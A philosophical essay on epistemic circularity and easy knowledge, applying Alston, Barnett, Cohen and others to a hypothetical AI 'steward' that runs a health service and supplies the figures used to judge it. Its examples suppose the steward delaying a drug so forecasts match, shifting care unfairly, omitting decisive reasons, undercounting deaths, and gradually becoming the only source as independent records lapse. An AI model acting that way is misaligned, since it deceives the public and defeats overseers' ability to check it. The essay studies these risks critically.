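# Epistemic circularity in judging an AI steward by the information it supplies

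## An AI steward and the public that must judge it

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it absurd to use reasoning to prove that human reasoning is sound. He compared this to trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, an honest man and a liar would both say yes, so the answer doesn't show which he is. Reid was criticizing Descartes, who had argued that God exists and is no deceiver, and that our God-given faculties can therefore be trusted. Descartes needed those same faculties to follow his own argument. In *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*, the philosopher William Alston (1985) quotes Reid's complaint that every argument of this kind amounts to "taking their own testimony for their veracity".

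The difficulty is mild with an actual man, because his neighbours and creditors each know things about him and nobody has to rely on his word. It is severe with the human faculties, because people have no second set to check the first with. An AI system that ran a large part of a country would fall somewhere between these cases, and its position would determine how much the public's judgement of it was worth.

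An AI steward is an AI system that a society has entrusted with running much of its affairs for the benefit of its members. No such system exists as of October 2026. A system counts as a steward however well or badly it does the job. It might allocate hospital budgets, set bus timetables, assess taxes and draft regulations, and it would also produce most of the figures and reports on how this work was going. If the public judges the steward mainly by those figures and reports, the question is how reliable that judgement is, and whether it could be made more reliable without a separate source of facts.

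### How a public could come to depend on a steward for its facts

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how a society could drift towards this position without anyone choosing it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but more importantly because these systems depend on human labour and thought. A system that neglects people too badly loses the workers, taxpayers and soldiers it needs, though AI could end that dependence.

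In the US economy, payments for labour have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. People therefore do most of the production and consume most of what is produced. If AI systems come to do the work better or more cheaply, workers will no longer receive most of the money, and firms that don't insist on close human oversight will outcompete firms that do. In culture, people increasingly get their news, analysis and entertainment through AI intermediaries, which select and interpret the material for each person.

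A government that depends on taxes from AI profits has less need of productive citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to oil states, whose rulers get their revenue from rents and can give the population less attention. Politicians may still formally make the decisions while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

Much of this argument about influence also applies to information, because the people who staff a system can see what happens inside it. A hospital with 2,000 employees has 2,000 possible witnesses to a false report about its wards. If software and robots do most of the work, the hospital may treat patients just as well, but hardly anyone will be there to notice a false report. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about officials. Citizens can question a human official and hold her to account, but the decision-making of AI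 systems may be too complex for people to review, and any review may itself require more AI. They add that, for many of these systems, people lack outside reference points for judging whether the system still serves them.

The argument rests on incentives and historical parallels. Kulveit and colleagues give no date or probability of their own for the outcome, and the drift could stop. They list counter-measures, including laws that require human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect measures that limit AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, because each one sacrifices something of value, which gives people a reason to get around it.

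The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe also has many AI systems competing and interacting, with no single steward in charge. When rival companies and ministries run different systems, one system's output can contradict another's, and a journalist can ask why. A society with one steward has no rival outputs to compare. The steward is therefore a more extreme case than theirs, at least in this respect, and real arrangements would probably be more mixed. A steward might be the only source on hospital spending and one of several on rainfall. Whether people can trust the steward is then a separate question for each subject on which they have no other source, and it arises whether or not the rest of the disempowerment story comes true.

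### Sources, reliability and trustworthiness

A *source* is anything whose output people base beliefs on, such as eyesight, a thermometer, a witness or an AI system. The *reliability* of a source is its tendency to yield true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it. Alston reads Reid's claims about the human faculties in roughly this way, as claims that the faculties mostly yield true beliefs. A bathroom scale that is accurate to within half a kilogram for any adult is reliable even though it gives useless readings for letters, because people don't normally weigh letters on it.

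A public choosing whether to keep a steward wants to know about more than its reliability. It wants to know about its *trustworthiness*, meaning that the steward reports truthfully and governs in people's interest, including where nobody checks. Suppose a bookkeeper's accounts are correct in every month in which the auditor calls. Her employer has good evidence about those months, but he wants to know about the others.

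A *channel* is a route by which facts reach the public. An *independent channel* is one whose contents the steward cannot set, select or alter. The definition includes selection because a steward that could not change any hospital's death count could still shape what the public believes by choosing which hospitals' counts to release.

### A health service with a ten-year record

Suppose an AI steward runs the health service of a country of ten million people. Each January it publishes a forecast of that year's death rate, and the following spring it publishes the outcome. It promises to explain any gap. It also answers whatever citizens ask about the service, at any hour and at any length. In a typical year, the forecast and the published outcome are both 9.1 deaths per 1,000 people, or 91,000 deaths. After ten years, every forecast matches its published outcome.

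Many citizens would find this record reassuring, although the steward supplied both the forecasts and the outcomes that confirm them. They also could not easily test it against their own experience. Someone who knows 200 people of about average age and health would expect to hear of 1.8 deaths a year among them if the true rate were 9.1 per 1,000, and 2.0 if it were a tenth higher. No one person could notice that difference, even over ten years. The steward does not control what she sees for herself, but she can learn almost nothing about the death rate that way unless she pools what she knows with a great many others.

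The steward in this example gives the public *data*, *analyses* and *explanations*. The data are records of things like deaths, beds and spending, and they can be false or incomplete. An analysis is what the steward concludes from the data, such as the forecast, or a finding that a new screening programme saved 400 lives. It can mislead even when every record behind it is correct, for example if the steward compared the year after the programme began with an unusually bad year before it. An explanation gives reasons, and it can mislead by leaving some out. Asked why it closed a rural clinic, the steward might truthfully cite falling patient numbers and the cost of repairs but omit the consideration that decided the matter.

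Outsiders can check some of these more easily than others. They can in principle check a death toll by counting graves. A second statistician can redo an analysis if she can get the records and has reason to think them genuine. But an explanation of why the steward did something is partly a claim about what went on inside the steward, and outsiders have far less to compare it with. AI systems already give accounts of their own workings, and researchers have begun to test how accurate these are. The difficulty of checking explanations matters because most citizens would probably rely on them. Few people read mortality tables, and many would be satisfied if the steward answered their questions clearly and patiently.

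### Accuracy, competence and good conduct

The public wants to know whether the steward's statements are true, whether it is competent, and whether it governs in people's interest. A steward might have any combination of these qualities. One might report its own blunders candidly. Another might be skilful and well-meaning but understate an epidemic because it calculated that panic would kill more people than the disease. A third might be truthful and skilful but run the service for the convenience of whoever controls its budget. Trustworthiness covers truthful reporting and good conduct but not competence, so people could reasonably trust a steward that admits its blunders and still want it replaced.

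Suppose, although the public could not know this, that an outside body counted the dead in each of the ten years and got the same totals, so every published outcome is true. What follows about the rest of the information the steward supplies?

Accurate forecasts of the death rate are only limited evidence of the steward's competence. Outside wars and epidemics, a country's death rate tends to change little from year to year, so repeating last year's figure would often come close. Ten exact matches would still be better than that, and they would be some evidence of skill, but only of skill in forecasting. A steward can accurately foresee a poor result, and a rate of 9.1 could be poor for a country with this much money and this many doctors.

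The ten matches establish almost nothing about whether the steward is behaving well, even if every figure is correct. Suppose the country is divided into a north and a south with five million people each, and each has 45,500 deaths a year at first. The steward moves surgeons and equipment from the north to the south, where the more influential citizens live. Deaths in the north rise by 1,000 a year to 46,500, and deaths in the south fall by 1,000 to 44,500. The national total is still 91,000 and the rate is still 9.1, so the forecast and the published outcome are both correct.

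There is also a problem that arises because the steward runs the service whose results it forecasts. A weather forecaster cannot make it rain, but a steward has some power over the death rate. Suppose that a cheap new drug becomes available in March and would prevent 2,000 deaths by December, which would bring the rate down to 8.9. The January forecast was 9.1. A steward that introduces the drug at once will miss its forecast and have a gap to explain, while a steward that waits until the new year will match it. If the public has come to treat the match as the sign of a good steward, it is rewarding the delay. None of this requires a false figure at any point. (An honest steward could of course introduce the drug and explain the gap, and a sensible public would be delighted. The trouble is only that the ten-year run of matches, taken alone, counts in favour of the wrong steward.)

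A death rate also leaves out such things as pain, waiting times, and whether patients have any say in their treatment. More indicators would help, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that indicators of the usual kind could ever be enough. In their milder scenarios, crime and petty corruption fall, tax revenue rises, public services work more efficiently and the economy grows, while citizens become less and less able to influence how the country is run. They count that as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls. A reader could object that people who are healthy and safe have got what they wanted from government. But this is a disagreement about what is in people's interest, and accurate figures on crime or growth can't settle it.

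Asking people whether they are content has its own weakness in a society with an AI steward. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. If citizens have learned what a good health service looks like mostly from the steward's own analyses and explanations, the steward has partly produced their satisfaction. Their answers are still some evidence, since people can tell they are in pain without reading a report, but they are weaker evidence on questions where people cannot check what they have read against their own experience, such as whether the country could have afforded twice as many nurses.

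Evidence could still show whether the steward has behaved well. Death rates for each region would reveal the transfer of surgeons from north to south, and a comparison with a neighbouring country that introduced the drug in March would reveal the delay. These facts are no harder to understand than the national rate. But somebody has to think of asking for them, and the steward keeps the only records of most of them.

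## Epistemic circularity and Alston's account of it

If the steward keeps the only records, citizens can test its ten-year record only by comparing its figures with its other figures. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) worked out what this kind of comparison can establish, using the human senses as his example. He judged circular arguments more favorably than one might expect.

### Checking the senses with the senses

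Alston asks what could justify the belief that sense perception is reliable. He doesn't think the belief is self-evident, so anyone who holds it rationally needs reasons. The simplest come from a *track-record argument*, which infers that a source is reliable from its past successes. To make one for the senses, someone would collect a large and varied sample of beliefs formed by looking, listening and touching, and find out how many were true. Alston supposes that 97% were.

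It is hard to find out how many were true. In Alston's example, somebody looks out of a kitchen window and believes that a goldfinch is outside. A second person could check by looking too, but then he relies on his own eyes. He could set up a camera, but somebody has to look at the photographs. He could use one instrument to read the photographs and another to record the first one's output, but somebody would still have to read a dial. Alston even imagines a science of ecology so advanced that it could place a goldfinch at the window by calculation, as astronomers located Neptune without having seen it. Both the calculation and the laws behind it would still start from facts that people had observed.

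Less direct arguments have the same difficulty. Beliefs based on the senses let people predict and control events, and different observers mostly agree, which would be odd if the senses were misleading. But people use their senses to check this, by looking to see whether a prediction came true and listening to find out whether others agree.

Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. He hasn't shown that an argument from pure reason of the kind Descartes attempted must fail.

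### A conclusion assumed in practice

The track-record argument has a long list of premises like "At noon Anna formed the perceptual belief that there was a goldfinch outside, and there was a goldfinch outside." Its conclusion, that sense experience is a reliable source of belief, is not among them. The argument is therefore not *logically circular*, because a logically circular argument has its conclusion as one of its premises. An example is "The steward is honest, therefore the steward is honest." That argument is valid, since the conclusion must be true if the premise is, but nobody could learn anything from it.

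The track-record argument is circular in a less obvious way. Someone who relies on her eyesight to assert that there was a goldfinch assumes "in practice", as Alston puts it, that her senses are reliable. She may never have put the assumption into words, and she doesn't reason from it, but if she asked why she should accept her premises, she would have to answer that her senses are reliable. A critic who kept challenging the premises would eventually force her to give the same answer. A person who truly rejected the reliability of the senses would have no reason to accept the premises, so the argument could not rationally convince him.

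Alston calls this fault *epistemic circularity*. An argument for a source's reliability has it when the arguer can accept the premises only by relying on that source. Humans have no other way of finding out about goldfinches, but beings that had one could use the same premises without circularity, so the fault doesn't come from the argument's form or the meaning of its sentences.

Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, build this into a definition. On their account, an argument for a source's reliability is circular for a thinker if she relied on the source for at least one premise and would not otherwise have been justified in believing it. Suppose two people argue that the steward is reliable because its death toll for their town was correct last year. One is the town's undertaker, who kept his own records of the deaths, and the other has seen only what the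 steward published. The argument is circular for the second person but not for the undertaker.

### Why the circle need not prevent justification

Alston rejects the natural conclusion that epistemically circular arguments are worthless, but he first sets out the case for it. An argument can justify a belief only if the arguer is justified in believing the premises and the argument could supply some justification that the conclusion didn't already have. Suppose that nobody is justified in believing what she sees until she is justified in believing that her sight is reliable. To argue from what she sees to the reliability of her sight, she would already need to be justified in believing the conclusion, so the argument couldn't give her that justification. If every argument for the reliability of the senses is circular, she could never become justified in believing what she sees.

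Alston denies that she must first be justified in believing the conclusion. He appeals to the principle that a person who believes something because it appears so to her senses is justified in believing it, unless she has an overriding reason to the contrary. So she can see a goldfinch and be justified in believing that it is there without having any view about the reliability of sight. In practice she still assumes that sight is reliable, but she doesn't need to have justified that assumption. Once she has enough beliefs of this kind, she can infer from them that her senses are reliable, and that conclusion becomes justified.

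Alston defends the principle against the worry that it is too lenient by arguing that the stricter rule has no natural stopping point. Suppose that seeing what looks like a goldfinch isn't enough, and that she also needs a justified belief that experiences like this are a good guide to the truth. By the same reasoning, the experience and that belief together shouldn't be enough either, unless she is also justified in believing that beliefs based on both are generally true. The demand could go on growing forever. At some point, being in a certain condition has to be enough, and Alston sees no reason why that point should come at the second step rather than the first.

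Alston argues only that circularity by itself doesn't prevent the argument from justifying its conclusion. Whether it does justify it depends on whether the principle is true and whether the arguer has generalised sensibly from her sample. If she notices the circle and begins to regard the exercise as a "meaningless charade", Alston says, she may lose confidence and may even refuse to draw the inference, but her premises support the conclusion exactly as well as they did before.

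Alston concedes that the argument cannot rationally persuade a person who doesn't already rely on the source, at least in practice. But it can lead someone who relies on her senses without thinking about it to believe explicitly that they are reliable, and it can reassure someone who keeps using her senses while wondering whether this is rational.

The concession matters little in the case of the senses, because practically everyone relies on them. It would be a much bigger problem for a steward's defenders, because some citizens would have opposed the steward from the start and others would not have made up their minds. An argument built from the steward's own figures gives neither group a reason to change its view, and both would be rational to ignore it. Lynch and Silva think this kind of failure matters in civil society generally, because people who have to make practical decisions together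 have good reason to want to defend their ways of forming beliefs to one another, with reasons the others can recognise as reasons.

### Crystal balls and false death tolls

Alston worried that a source could pass this test too easily. In a 1993 book, from which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he pointed out that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a gazer can likewise use its track record to show that it is. Every line of her notebook might read "The ball showed rain in Lima, and it was raining in Lima", with the ball as her only authority on the weather there. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to separate the sources they can trust from the ones they can't, and a notebook like this doesn't help them. Alston said much the same in a 2006 restatement that Lynch and Silva discuss. Someone who is unsure about a source isn't helped by hearing that, if it is reliable,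 a circular argument can show that it is.

The encyclopedia suggests that Alston used the word "show" in two senses, which might explain why this can look like a retreat from the 1986 paper. In one sense, a person shows something if she has a good argument for it with justified premises, and a circular argument may meet that standard. In the other sense, she has to convince an audience, which a circular argument can't do if the audience doubts the source.

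Suppose that 100,000 people died each year and the steward's health figures always missed 9,000 of them. Its forecasts and reported outcomes would both be 91,000 deaths, the same as those of an accurate steward in a country where 91,000 people died. Citizens under the two stewards would have identical documents and could make identical arguments. On Alston's view, citizens under the accurate steward might be justified in their confidence while the others were not, but neither group could tell from the documents which one it was.

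Lynch and Silva describe a similar standoff between two people. Susan forms beliefs in the ordinary way, so when she seems to see a lake, she believes that there is a lake. Sally has the same experience but concludes that she is in a computer simulation and there is no lake, although she always acts as if there were one. Susan can give a track-record argument for her method, but she then realises that Sally could give one for her own method by using that method to check its record. Lynch and Silva think that nobody could blame Susan for losing some confidence. But they argue that Alston's view makes this hard to accept. It implies that Susan's belief is still justified, and she knows enough philosophy to be justified in thinking so, yet it seems wrong to judge that a belief is justified and refuse to hold it.

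Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, argues that circular arguments never justify their conclusions. Crystal balls, tea leaves and gut feelings can all be given flattering track records by using them to check themselves, and unreliable sources are common. A person who trusted sources because of such track records would therefore often be wrong. Bondy infers that the method is unreliable, and so gives no justification even when the source is reliable.

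The philosopher Hilary Kornblith suggested an exception for someone who unconsciously senses which sources are reliable and gives circular arguments only for those. Bondy replies that such a person might well end up with justified beliefs, but because of her own ability and not because the argument is good, just as a great hockey player can do well with a bad stick.

The public doesn't need to settle this dispute before judging a steward. Alston thinks a circular argument can justify a belief and Bondy thinks it can't, but they agree that such an argument won't help anyone tell a reliable source from an unreliable one. People need to be able to tell the two apart when they decide whether to keep the steward.

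### Asking the source, and scoring it by its own answers

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, distinguishes two ways to use a source's word as evidence for its reliability. He imagines a man called Raymond on an island of knights, who answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves, who answer every one incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. Raymond meets an islander and has no idea which kind he is. Raymond asks him whether he is a knight, hears "yes", and believes it. This is *self-verification*, which means believing a source is reliable because it says it is.

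A member of parliament would be doing the same if she asked the steward whether its hospital statistics were accurate and took its word for it. If the steward added a 300-page account of its quality controls, she would have many more claims to check, but if she had no means of checking them, she would still be in Raymond's position.

*Bootstrapping* is less direct, because the person never asks the source about itself. She takes its answers on other subjects as true and then counts them as successes. A driver does this if she credits her fuel gauge with a perfect record when the gauge is her only evidence of the fuel level. The steward's ten-year run of successful forecasts involves bootstrapping, because the steward also produces the published outcomes used to check the forecasts.

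People could easily do this without noticing. Suppose a newspaper picks 50 statements by the steward about class sizes, checks each one against the national schools database, and reports that all 50 were correct. The database has its own name and website, but the steward compiles it and drew the 50 statements from it.

Barnett points out that self-verification can have an unfavourable result. Half the fools on the island would have said "no" to Raymond, so a "yes" makes it somewhat less likely that he has met a fool. But it doesn't help him tell a knight from a knave, because a knave answers incorrectly and so also says "yes". This is the difficulty Reid raised about the honest man and the liar.

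Bootstrapping leads to the conclusion that a source is reliable, whatever the source reports. If the steward had put the average class at 31 pupils instead of 24, the database would also have contained 31, and the newspaper would have recorded another success for the steward. The steward's health forecasts are a slightly better test, because a forecast in January could fail to match the figure published the following spring. But a match would still show only that the steward's two figures agreed.

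### The objection that perception is circular too

People trust their eyes and their memories, although they can't verify either without using it. A defender of the steward could say that it is unfair to accept this trust but object to judging the steward by information it supplies.

Alston's paper gives this objection some support. Suppose a woman tries to show that she is justified in trusting her senses, and in accepting every premise she uses to show it. She will soon have to defend the principle that perceptual beliefs are justified. On Alston's view, that principle can be true only if the senses are reliable, so she ends up using as a premise what she set out to establish. This makes her argument logically circular, which even Alston regards as fatal. He thinks something similar would happen whichever source she started with, because there are a limited number of kinds of source and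 she would eventually return to one she had already used. We can support any particular belief as securely as we like, he says, but we can't also support everything that this support depends on. A public that insisted on verifying a steward, and every source it used to do so, would be setting a standard that no source could meet.

But the public can reasonably ask for much less. A steward isn't basic in Alston's sense as long as other sources can check it. For example, volunteers could record every death in forty towns for a year and compare their totals with the steward's figures for those towns. This would be a track-record argument, but the correct answers wouldn't come from the steward. Bondy notes that most track-record arguments outside philosophy are non-circular in this way.

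The volunteers would rely on their own eyes and memories, which are also unproved. But a citizen who accepts the steward's figures relies on hers too, to read the figures and compare them with last year's, and she assumes in addition that the steward is reliable. The volunteers would test that additional assumption using faculties that everybody already trusts. Nobody could test perception as a whole in this way, because people have no other means of finding out what is around them.

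Alston's argument against the stricter rule also doesn't give people a reason to trust the steward without checking it. The argument shows that people have to rely on some source without justifying it first. They already rely on their senses this way, and it doesn't follow that they may do the same with any other source they like, particularly one they can test.

Alston also gave a practical defence of relying on perception, which the encyclopedia quotes from his 1993 book. People have to form beliefs somehow, and their only option is to use methods that are firmly rooted in their lives and extremely difficult to give up. This defence doesn't apply to a new steward, because a country could stop relying on its hospital statistics far more easily than its citizens could stop relying on their eyes. It also shows at most that it is sensible to keep using a method, not that the method leads to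 true beliefs. Alston later abandoned the defence.

Barnett sketches a different reply. He thinks that people may use their own faculties without first having evidence that these are reliable, but that they need such evidence before they trust an external source, such as a gauge or another person. A steward would count as an external source no matter how long people had lived with it. If Barnett is right, people would need independent evidence that the steward is reliable before trusting it, even if nobody could provide that evidence. His distinction is open to dispute, because children believe their parents long before they have evidence that their parents are reliable, and it would be odd to say that none of those beliefs is justified.

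### How a steward could become basic in practice

The reply that the steward is not basic works only while the other sources exist. Suppose that when the steward takes over the health service, its count of deaths can be checked against town hall registers, funeral directors' books, life insurers' claims records, and a university's yearly household survey. For five years, all four agree closely with the steward.

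Then the town halls hand registration over to the steward, because it is quicker. The university ends its survey, which is expensive and has never found a discrepancy. The insurers stop asking families for certificates and buy death notices from the steward instead. The funeral directors move to the steward's booking software and throw away their paper books. Each of these decisions is sensible enough on its own, and five years of agreement make it look safer. But every death count now comes from the steward, including those the insurers and funeral directors publish under their own names.

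If the reasons for trusting one source come from a second, and the reasons for trusting the second come from the first, Alston says the argument runs in a "slightly larger" circle. Here the insurers' totals appear to confirm the steward's, but the accuracy of the insurers' totals depends on the death notices that the steward sold them. A citizen who didn't know about the sale would think she had two independent sources.

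The five years of agreement would still be some evidence of the steward's accuracy. A citizen could argue that the steward was accurate when others could check it and has probably remained so. The argument is reasonable if little has changed, but weaker if engineers have since replaced the steward's software or the steward has acquired a reason to hide deaths. If the old survey results survive only in an archive that the steward runs, then even the premise that it once agreed with the survey comes from the steward.

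A steward in this position would still not be basic in quite the way perception seems to be. Alston's definition covers every cogent argument anyone could give, and people could always go back to counting the dead. In a tenth of the country, they would have about 25 deaths a day to record. The steward would be basic *in practice*, meaning that nobody at the time had premises from any other source. On Lynch and Silva's definition, this could happen to some citizens well before others. The undertaker who kept his paper books could still give a non-circular argument about his own town after everyone else had lost the ability to give one.

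How hard it would be to undo this depends on the subject. Deaths are fairly easy to count again, because families know who has died. A claim that a tax change had raised employment by 0.3% would be harder to check, because people would need records from thousands of firms, and economists who could analyse them without the steward's help. If the firms had all moved their accounts to the steward and the universities had stopped training economists, it could take a decade before anyone could tell whether the figure was right.

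## Bootstrapping and the problem of easy knowledge

Alston thinks people can be justified in believing what they see without first having reason to think their sight is reliable. Many philosophers agree, and some say the same about other sources, such as instruments and witnesses. But if a person may believe a source before she knows anything about it, she can collect its outputs, count each one as correct, and conclude that the source is reliable without checking anything.

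### Roxanne's fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave the best-known example in 2000 as an objection to *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. In it, Roxanne drives a car whose fuel gauge is in fact reliable. She has no reason to think the gauge is reliable or unreliable, and no other way to check her fuel level.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, goes through her reasoning. On the first day she sees that the gauge reads "full". Her eyesight is reliable, so according to reliabilism this belief is justified. She then concludes that the tank is full. This belief is justified too, because she formed it by reading a reliable gauge. From these two beliefs she deduces that the reading matched the contents of the tank. On other days the gauge reads "half" or "quarter", and she deduces a match in the same way each time. After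 many days she infers that the gauge always matches the tank, and so is reliable.

Under reliabilism, every step seems justified, including the last, since generalising from a long run of cases is usually a good way to form beliefs. But Roxanne has only looked at the same dial many times. Briesen points out in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* that she never checked the gauge against a dipstick in the tank.

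### The steward's record in the same steps

Suppose a citizen has read the steward's health reports for ten years and has no other information about deaths in her country. She might reason like this:

1. In each of the ten years, the steward forecast a death rate and later published an outcome equal to the forecast.
2. The published outcomes were the true death rates.
3. So the steward's health figures were correct in all ten years.
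4. So the steward's health figures are reliable.
5. So the steward can be trusted.

The citizen can confirm the first line by reading the reports. The second line corresponds to Roxanne's belief that the tank is full, because the citizen accepts it only on the steward's word. The third and fourth lines match Roxanne's conclusions that the readings were correct and that the gauge is reliable. The last line has no counterpart in Roxanne's case, because a fuel gauge has no other function and nobody worries about how it works when the driver isn't looking at it.

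The citizen has one advantage over Roxanne, because the steward's forecasts could have failed to match the published outcomes. A mismatch would have counted against the steward's skill at forecasting, but not against the accuracy of the published outcomes.

Even a missed forecast might have done little damage to a citizen's trust in the steward. If the steward had forecast 9.1 deaths per 1,000 and later published 9.4, it might have attributed the gap to an unusually severe strain of flu. A citizen who accepted this explanation would think the steward had been unlucky with its forecast and candid about the result, and she might trust its figures more than before.

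### The red table

The philosopher Stewart Cohen named the *problem of easy knowledge* in 2002. Easy knowledge is supposed knowledge that someone gains with too little work for it to count as knowledge, such as knowledge that a source is reliable or that appearances aren't misleading her on a particular occasion. Roxanne's bootstrapping is one way to get it. Cohen also described a shorter way, which needs only one observation and some deduction. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) sets out this second way.

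Cohen's son wants a red table for his room. In the shop they find one that looks red, but the boy worries that it might be a white table with red lights shining on it. Cohen tells him that the table looks red, so it is red. If it is red, then it isn't a white table under red lights. So it isn't a white table under red lights.

Each step looks acceptable, but this is plainly no way to find out about the lighting. Someone who wanted to know would look up at the bulbs or carry the table to a window. Cohen noticed that the quick argument, if it worked, would also oddly make his ordinary evidence against the boy's suggestion unnecessary. That evidence is based on what he knows about how often anyone lights things this way.

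McBride gives a version in which Danny says that he has a red table in his office, and the listener concludes that Danny wasn't lying. A citizen can reason the same way about a steward. It reports that 91,000 people died last year, so she concludes that 91,000 people died. From this she infers that the steward didn't leave out 9,000 deaths from a true total of 100,000. She could dismiss any suspicion of this kind in a few seconds, however serious, without checking the steward's report.

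One response is that the father's argument is fine but doesn't help somebody who already has doubts. Markie (2005), in *Easy knowledge*, distinguishes between passing support from premises to a conclusion and avoiding begging the question against a sceptic. An inference might do the first without the second. Alston conceded something close to this about circular arguments.

Cohen tried to answer this with a later version of the story, quoted in McBride's next chapter, *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*. The boy now accepts that his father knows the table isn't a white one under red lights, and is just curious about how his father knows. His father gives the same answer as before, and Cohen still finds it unsatisfactory. If Cohen is right, even a citizen who had never doubted the steward would learn nothing about its honesty by reasoning in this way, so the argument's fault isn't only that it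 fails to persuade.

### Cohen's principle and the problem of the criterion

Both kinds of easy knowledge require that a person can learn from a source before she knows that it is reliable. Cohen calls what she learns in this way *basic knowledge*. (This differs from Alston's "basic source".) *Cohen's principle* is that a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. If the principle is true, Roxanne doesn't know that her tank is full, so she can't use that as a premise to show that her gauge is reliable.

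Cohen argued that a theory allows bootstrapping exactly when it allows a source to justify beliefs before the person is justified in thinking the source reliable. Titelbaum notes that Cohen defended this claim by examining several theories one at a time, which falls short of a general proof. The list includes much more than reliabilism. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, points out that it also includes theories on which an experience is evidence by itself, so that a person who seems to see a red cube needs no further reason to believe that there is one.

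Applying Cohen's principle to every source is the obvious remedy, but it makes it hard to see how anybody could know anything. Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, states the difficulty as two claims: people can't have justified beliefs from perception unless they already have justification for thinking perception reliable, and they can't have that justification unless they already have justified beliefs from perception. If both claims are true, nobody has ever had a justified belief from perception.

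This leads to the ancient *problem of the criterion* (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). People need some knowledge to tell good sources of knowledge from bad ones, but they can't have that knowledge until they have identified the good sources. In *Frictional Coherentism*, Wright (2011) discusses the difficulty as a dilemma. Rejecting Cohen's principle seems to let people bootstrap, but accepting it leaves them with no way to begin. He adds that "problem of easy knowledge" usually refers only to the trouble with rejecting the principle.

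Altschul also objects to the view that we can know things through perception only if we have reason to think it reliable. A young child who sees a red cube knows that it is there, but she may be unable even to think that her perception is reliable, let alone give a reason for thinking so. A theory that denies her this knowledge demands more sophistication than ordinary knowledge needs.

Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by holding that neither kind of knowledge comes first. Cohen (2002) sketched a view in which a person's beliefs about the world and her belief that her senses are reliable support each other as parts of a whole. Steup (2019), in *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, also argues that the two can depend on each other harmlessly. This is more plausible for the senses than for the citizen's ten reports. Sight, touch, hearing and memory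 can conflict in many ways but mostly don't. The reports all come from one system, which could make them agree whatever had happened.

The dilemma is also much less serious when the source is a steward, because a citizen can refuse to trust the steward's figures unchecked without having to doubt everything. She could follow Barnett in treating external sources differently from her own faculties, and apply Cohen's principle to stewards and fuel gauges but not to her senses. Titelbaum describes a 2004 theory of Wright's that makes a similar division. It entitles people to rely on a few fundamental sources, such as perception, without evidence that they are reliable, but Roxanne would need evidence about her gauge.

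### Whether she may believe the published figures

Philosophers who think Roxanne makes a mistake disagree about where she makes it. Barnett thinks she makes it on the first day, when she believes that the tank is full. He reaches this view by asking what happens if we let her keep that belief.

Suppose Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full. She can also see that the gauge reads "full", and it follows from these two facts that the reading is correct. It would be very odd for her to accept both facts, see what follows from them, and remain undecided about it. So she seems to be justified in believing that the reading is correct.

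The same happens when she generalises. Suppose she justifiably believes that the gauge was right ten days in a row. If it had five possible readings and gave them at random, it would have a 1 in 5¹⁰ chance of being right every time, or about one in ten million. She could hardly believe that all ten readings were correct and have no opinion about whether the gauge was reliable.

Someone might reply that Roxanne is justified in believing each reading but not all ten together, just as a reader can reasonably believe every sentence in a long book and still expect a mistake somewhere. But Barnett points out that small risks of error add up to a large one only over many readings, while far fewer are enough to make it very unlikely that a random gauge would always be right. He concludes that Roxanne either is justified in believing the gauge is reliable or was never justified in believing its readings,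 and he thinks the second is much easier to accept.

On Barnett's view, the citizen's mistake is to believe that the published outcomes were the true death rates. Using the steward's figures to judge the steward involves no special error. She would make the same mistake if she used them to choose a hospital, because she would be relying on a source she has no reason to think reliable.

The view is demanding because a citizen who followed it could not claim to know roughly how many people died in her country last year, or anything else she accepts only on the steward's word. Altschul's complaint about sophistication also applies, at least for people who believe what others tell them without having thought about reliability. Barnett softens the demand by letting people be as confident in a source's statements as they are in the source, so the citizen could treat 9.1 as a rough guide. But she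 couldn't then use that figure to become more confident in the steward.

### Whether the figures can support their own correctness

Other philosophers accept that people's ordinary beliefs are justified but object to what people infer from them. A good inference usually passes justification from its premises to its conclusion. In Altschul's example, a detective finds Smith's fingerprints on a murder weapon, concludes that Smith is the murderer, and deduces that Brown isn't. The fingerprints give him a reason to believe that Brown is innocent. Philosophers call this *transmission* of justification. It fails when a valid argument has justified premises that can't give anyone a reason to believe its conclusion.

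Barnett gives a standard example. If a wall is red, it isn't a white wall under red light. But someone who knows the wall is red only by looking at it can't use that knowledge to rule out a white wall under red light, because that would look the same.

Altschul uses transmission failure to explain what goes wrong in bootstrapping. His character Reggie, who does with his eyesight what Roxanne does with her gauge, sees something in front of him and notices that he is having an experience of it. He deduces that his experience is accurate on this occasion. Altschul accepts both premises but denies that the deduction gives Reggie any support for the conclusion. On his account, people hold simple perceptual beliefs by a kind of *entitlement*, which doesn't require reasons they could state, whereas inferred beliefs need *justification*, which does. He holds that inference alone can't turn entitlement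 into justification.

If the same is true of the steward, the citizen may believe that 9.1 people per 1,000 died, but her belief gives her no reason to think the steward's figure was correct, so she can't infer the third line of her argument from the second.

It seems strange to say "The death rate was 9.1, and the steward said it was 9.1, but I have no idea whether the steward was right." The principle of *closure* explains why. On this principle, someone who is justified in believing something, and can tell what follows from it, has justification for believing what follows. That justification can come from any source, so closure is compatible with transmission failure. In the red wall case, a person may well have independent justification for believing that the wall isn't a white one under red light, since she knows roughly how often people shine red lights on white walls.

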